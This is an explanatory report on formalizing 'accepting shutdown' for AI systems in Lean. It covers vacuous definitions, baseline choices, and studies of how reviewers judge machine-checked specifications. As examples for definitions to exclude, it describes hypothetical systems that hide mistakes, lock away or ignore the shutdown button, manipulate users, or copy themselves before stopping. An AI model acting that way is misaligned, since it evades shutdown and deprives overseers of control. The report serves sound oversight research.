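Each step records whether someone presses the button and whether the system is off. A history has a step for every time 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `produces` picks out the histories that the policy can produce. The last line states that if someone presses the button at time t in one of these histories, the system is off at some later time s.

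Lean would accept this definition because every part has the right type. The definition is also satisfiable. For example, a policy satisfies it if it has only one history, in which a press occurs at time 0 and the system is off from time 1 onward.

Now consider a policy under which nobody ever presses the button:

```lean
theorem never_pressed (produces : History → Prop)
    (never : ∀ h, produces h → ∀ t, ¬ (h t).pressed) :
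    AcceptsShutdown produces :=
  fun h hh t hp => absurd hp (never h hh t)
```

The theorem states that every such policy accepts shutdown. It is true vacuously, since a history without a press leaves nothing to check.

The theorem covers systems as different as one that works so well that nobody wants to stop it, one that locks the shutdown button in a box, and one that hides its mistakes so that nobody sees a reason to press the button. Lean proves the same result for all of them and flags none as a problem. An AI system could even present the theorem as a merit of its definition, because harmless systems pass automatically. Only someone who knows what the button is for can see that locking it away should not count as accepting shutdown.

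Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, distinguish two notions that the proposal treats as one. The weaker one requires the system to shut down whenever a shutdown request actually occurs, so a policy that never receives a request satisfies it. The stronger one requires that the system would shut down if someone intervened to make the request, even if the policy would never lead to one. This excludes a system that would ignore the shutdown button, but not one that would obey it and hides its mistakes so that nobody presses it.

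### Choosing a baseline

To exclude the system that hides its mistakes, the team could add a second condition that the policy must not make pressing less likely than it would be under some baseline. But if the AI system formalizes "some baseline" as "there exists a baseline", every policy passes, because a policy can serve as its own baseline.

A published Lean definition contains a similar mistake. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalizes a theory of rational choice between lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and uses it to define "aligned" AI preferences. According to a comment in the code, one clause ensures that the AI avoids catastrophic outcomes. But the clause requires only that, for any lottery p with a chance of catastrophe, the AI ranks some lottery q at least as high as p. Every AI meets this requirement, including one that seeks catastrophes, because q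 can be p itself.

Another clause in Li's code is supposed to make the AI respect clear human preferences, but as printed it does the opposite. If people consistently rank a cure above a disease, the clause requires the AI to rank the disease at least as high as the cure. Both clauses are well formed, so Lean would not reject them.

The team therefore has to fix one baseline and require:

Pr(press | policy) ≥ Pr(press | baseline).

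In Thornley's model, as Thorstad describes it, the system can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to press the button itself. This suggests leaving the button alone as a natural baseline. Suppose the three options lead to a press with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8, respectively. The condition then rules out trying to prevent a press and allows the other two options.

The meaning of "leaving the button alone" is less clear when everything the system does affects whether people press it. Research on side effects has the same difficulty, because it measures an AI system's impact against what would have happened by default. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing is a bad default for a system driving a car on a highway, since the car would probably crash. Suppose a passenger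 would press a shutdown button with probability 0.99 if the system did nothing, but 0.01 if it drove well. If doing nothing is the default, driving well counts as resisting shutdown.

Other baselines give wrong results in other cases. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes one that compares the world with its state when the system was first turned on. If the system has since done damage, people have more reason to press the button, but this baseline would let the system persuade them to be only as willing to press it as they were at the start. Another baseline compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. If the button broke yesterday, doing nothing would leave it broken, so a system that doesn't fix it passes, contrary to Soares's list. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) suggests following the road as a better default for a car, but warns that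 such a default is hard to define independently of the task.

Given the probabilities, Lean can prove that two baselines give different results for the good driver, but not which baseline is right, because that depends on which influences on the passenger count as interference. Driving well and hiding a fault can both reassure a passenger and lower the probability of a press, but only driving well seems an acceptable way to do so.

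Even the sign ≥ is a choice, because it allows a system to press its own shutdown button, and writing = instead would roughly amount to forbidding this. Thornley's version forbids it, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) lists the prohibition as a separate requirement. Thorstad drops the requirement, arguing that a system whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown.

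Carey and Everitt don't use a baseline. They require the system to ensure that its user is "vigilant", meaning that the user requests shutdown whenever continuing is expected to turn out worse than stopping. This creates a new loophole, since a system could make itself so indispensable that stopping it is always worse. They close it by requiring that shutting the system down leaves people, on average, no worse off than a neutral level. They acknowledge that these requirements still allow some manipulation. For example, a system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Their definition also needs a measure of what is good for the user, which is at least as contestable as a baseline.

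### What formal checks settle and what they leave open

The team now has two possible repairs. One adds the baseline condition, with leaving the button alone as the baseline. The other asks what would happen if someone did press. They give different verdicts on two kinds of system:

| System | Original definition | With the baseline condition | If someone did press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides its mistakes so that nobody presses, but would switch off | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
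| Gives nobody a reason to press, but would ignore the button | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Sometimes gets a press and then switches off | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Once someone has modeled the systems formally, Lean can check every entry. The first two rows prove that neither repair implies the other, so a team that wants to exclude both kinds of system needs both conditions.

Comparisons between definitions have to cover all policies. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that any two true statements are provably equivalent if the proof can use everything known about the subject. In that sense, 1 + 1 = 2 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. Proving that two theorems about shutdown are equivalent could therefore mean very little, whereas proving that two definitions accept exactly the same policies is informative.

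Trying to prove a claim can also reveal a hidden assumption. Suppose the AI system states that its definition guarantees shutdown within ten steps of a press. The proof fails because the formula allows the system to wait a million steps. The formula also allows the system to switch itself back on afterwards. The team can then decide whether to add a deadline and a requirement to stay off.

In general, each formal result leaves a related question for people:

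| What Lean can check | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|
| Some policy satisfies the definition | Whether the right policies satisfy it |
| Policies that never lead to a press satisfy it | Whether that is a defect |
| The two repairs are not equivalent | Which one to adopt, or whether to adopt both |
| Shutdown within ten steps needs a further condition | Whether a deadline matters for the purpose |

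*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many faults automatic checks of this kind can find. The tool searches for counterexamples to a Lean statement, tests whether its assumptions contradict each other, and drops each assumption in turn to see whether the statement is still provable. It was run on 1,527 statements already labeled for faithfulness, most of them AI translations of textbook exercises. Counting only counterexamples and contradictions, the tool flagged 47 statements, 45 of them labeled unfaithful. The other two were labeled faithful but were false as written, because they fail for n = 0. When unneeded assumptions also counted, the tool flagged 85 statements, 75 of them labeled unfaithful.

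But the checks found only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. The rest were true and consistent but about the wrong thing. These checks are generic. A person who understands the subject can ask for a more revealing lemma, such as `never_pressed`, but only if they already suspect the problem.

### Whether reviewers have less to read

Some researchers see formal methods as a way for people to oversee AI systems whose arguments are too long to read. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that a reviewer can leave the proof to Lean and concentrate on the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, which together are "a much smaller object". *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) makes a similar argument and describes a case where such a review worked. In a formalization of results in kinetic theory, a human reviewer noticed that a statement Lean had accepted was true only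 trivially, because a class of functions it referred to contained only the zero function.

In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) examined ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August 2026. They found that the files containing the statements make up 0.263% of the Lean code. For one result, a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, a reader would have to check 223 lines.

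Kallel and El Louadi nevertheless reach the opposite conclusion to Miranda's. The statement files import Mathlib but still introduce 218 definitions of their own. One file defines its own Turing machines and version of the class NP. The Connes file has 22 such definitions, and checking them takes a specialist in von Neumann algebras who can also read Lean. OpenAI's records list the release as "agent-reviewed". Four weeks after the release, people were still arguing about the Connes result. Kallel and El Louadi found no public sign that a qualified specialist had read the 223 lines and explained what they meant.

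They also argue that machine checking removes a safeguard. Mathematicians who worked through a proof line by line had to understand the objects in it, so they often noticed if the statement was wrong. Someone who reads only the statement loses that chance.

The evidence comes from two cases at one company, and unpublished reviews may have taken place. Both sides want a person to check the statement, so they disagree less than it appears. Miranda is right that there is much less to read, but Kallel and El Louadi are also right that the remaining text can be the hardest part and that few people can judge it. Guu makes the same point when complaining about the shortage of maintainers.

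The objection is stronger for contested concepts, because every important definition is new. Those definitions also depend on others, as Min and colleagues stress. The definition of `AcceptsShutdown` takes one line, but `off` is meaningless until someone specifies it. A system might stop its own program after starting a copy elsewhere. Carey and Everitt count a system as shut down only if any subagents have shut down too. A reviewer who read only that line would not know whether the team's definition of `off` included this requirement.

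### How people judge formally checked work

Two small studies give some idea of how well reviewers might do. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people understand formulas that, like the one for shutdown, state what must happen at various times. They showed 62 people a game of capture the flag and a formal specification for one team's plans. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some could lose, or no plan could meet it.

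Participants correctly judged whether a specification was valid 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve specifications, and when a specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. People familiar with formal methods did better overall, but they were as confident when wrong as when right. Rewriting the formulas in English made no significant difference.

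Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan instead of considering all the plans a specification allowed. Someone reviewing the shutdown definition could easily do the same. They might think of an obedient system, see that it satisfies the formula, and approve the definition without considering the system that locks the button away.

Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, studied 23 university students who, unlike the participants in that study, saw verdicts from a proof assistant. The LeanSide system translates each step of a student's proof into Lean, tries to verify it, and shows the student an English version of the Lean code. Verified steps appear in green.

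When green marks showed that the system had verified a proof a student doubted, the student became more confident only after comparing each step with what they had meant.

Other results support the worry about unearned trust. Students paid more attention to steps with error messages than to green ones, and did not always check whether the system had understood a green step correctly. Twenty of the 23 found it useful to know that there was Lean code behind the feedback, but learned nothing else they needed from reading it. One of the other three learned from comments in the code that a verified step was true only because it reduced to 0 = 0, not for the reason the student had in mind.

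Guo and colleagues required students to confirm the system's reading of every step before handing in their work. Students usually left this until the end, so some worked for a while from a misreading. The study was about homework proofs, with participants from one university. No study in this report tested whether experts become less careful about a new definition when Lean accepts it.

### What an AI system should submit with a definition

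These results suggest that a reviewer needs more than a formula and a note that Lean accepts it. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people several specifications to choose from and pairing each with examples of the behavior it allows. They have not tested either idea, but both address reviewers' tendency to approve whatever specification they are shown.

For the shutdown definition with the baseline condition added, a useful submission might contain:

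- Cases to include. A good driver whose passenger never needs the button should pass, and so should a system that switches off when someone presses.
- Cases to exclude. A system that locks the button away should fail, and so should one that hides its mistakes or would ignore a press.
- Consequences. The system should prove what follows from the definition, including unwelcome results such as `never_pressed` for the original version. It should also report that the revised version still accepts a system that would ignore the button.
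- Rejected alternatives. Doing nothing is a poor baseline because it counts good driving as resistance. Replacing ≥ with = would stop the system from pressing its own button, even to prevent a catastrophe.
- Departures from the informal notion. People ordinarily ask whether a system *tries* to avoid shutdown, while the definition considers only how likely a press is. It also sets no deadline for switching off.

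The definition accepts the case that would ignore a press, even though that case is on the list of cases to exclude. A reviewer who sees these two facts together can tell that the definition needs another condition. As with other tests of a definition, people should supply at least some of the expected verdicts.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) compares its definition of not resisting shutdown with Carey and Everitt's stronger one and states which conditions its own does not meet. It then explains that, as a result, a system can satisfy the definition while resisting for a time, and even while improperly influencing the decision to shut it down, provided that it shuts down later. Readers can use this to judge whether the definition is strong enough for a given purpose.

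Reviewers will probably have to ask an AI system for the alternative definitions it rejected. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026), Gyevnár and DeDeo asked three AI agents to take the next step at thousands of points in the history of nine Lean projects. The human contributors had removed 4,913 definitions (including lemmas), while the agents removed between 57 and 618. The agents mostly filled gaps in what was already there. An agent that treats its first definition as fixed will have few alternatives to report unless someone tells it to look for them.

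Kallel and El Louadi would add a record of who reviewed the statements, what qualifications the reviewers had, and which definitions do not come from an established library. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a Lean library called Tau Ceti that treats AI-written definitions as untrusted at first. The definitions gain trust as attempts to find faults in them fail and as they support later results.

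A review must also be tied to the version the reviewer read. If someone later changes the baseline, every theorem about accepting shutdown changes meaning, even though its text stays the same. ProofPatch therefore stores a fingerprint of each approved statement and of the project definitions it depends on, and flags the statement for a new review when any of them changes in substance. Che and colleagues tested this on 229 pairs of successive versions of Mathlib files, with 12,898 simulated approvals. The tool flagged 118 approvals for a new review, and in 78 of these the theorem's text had not changed.
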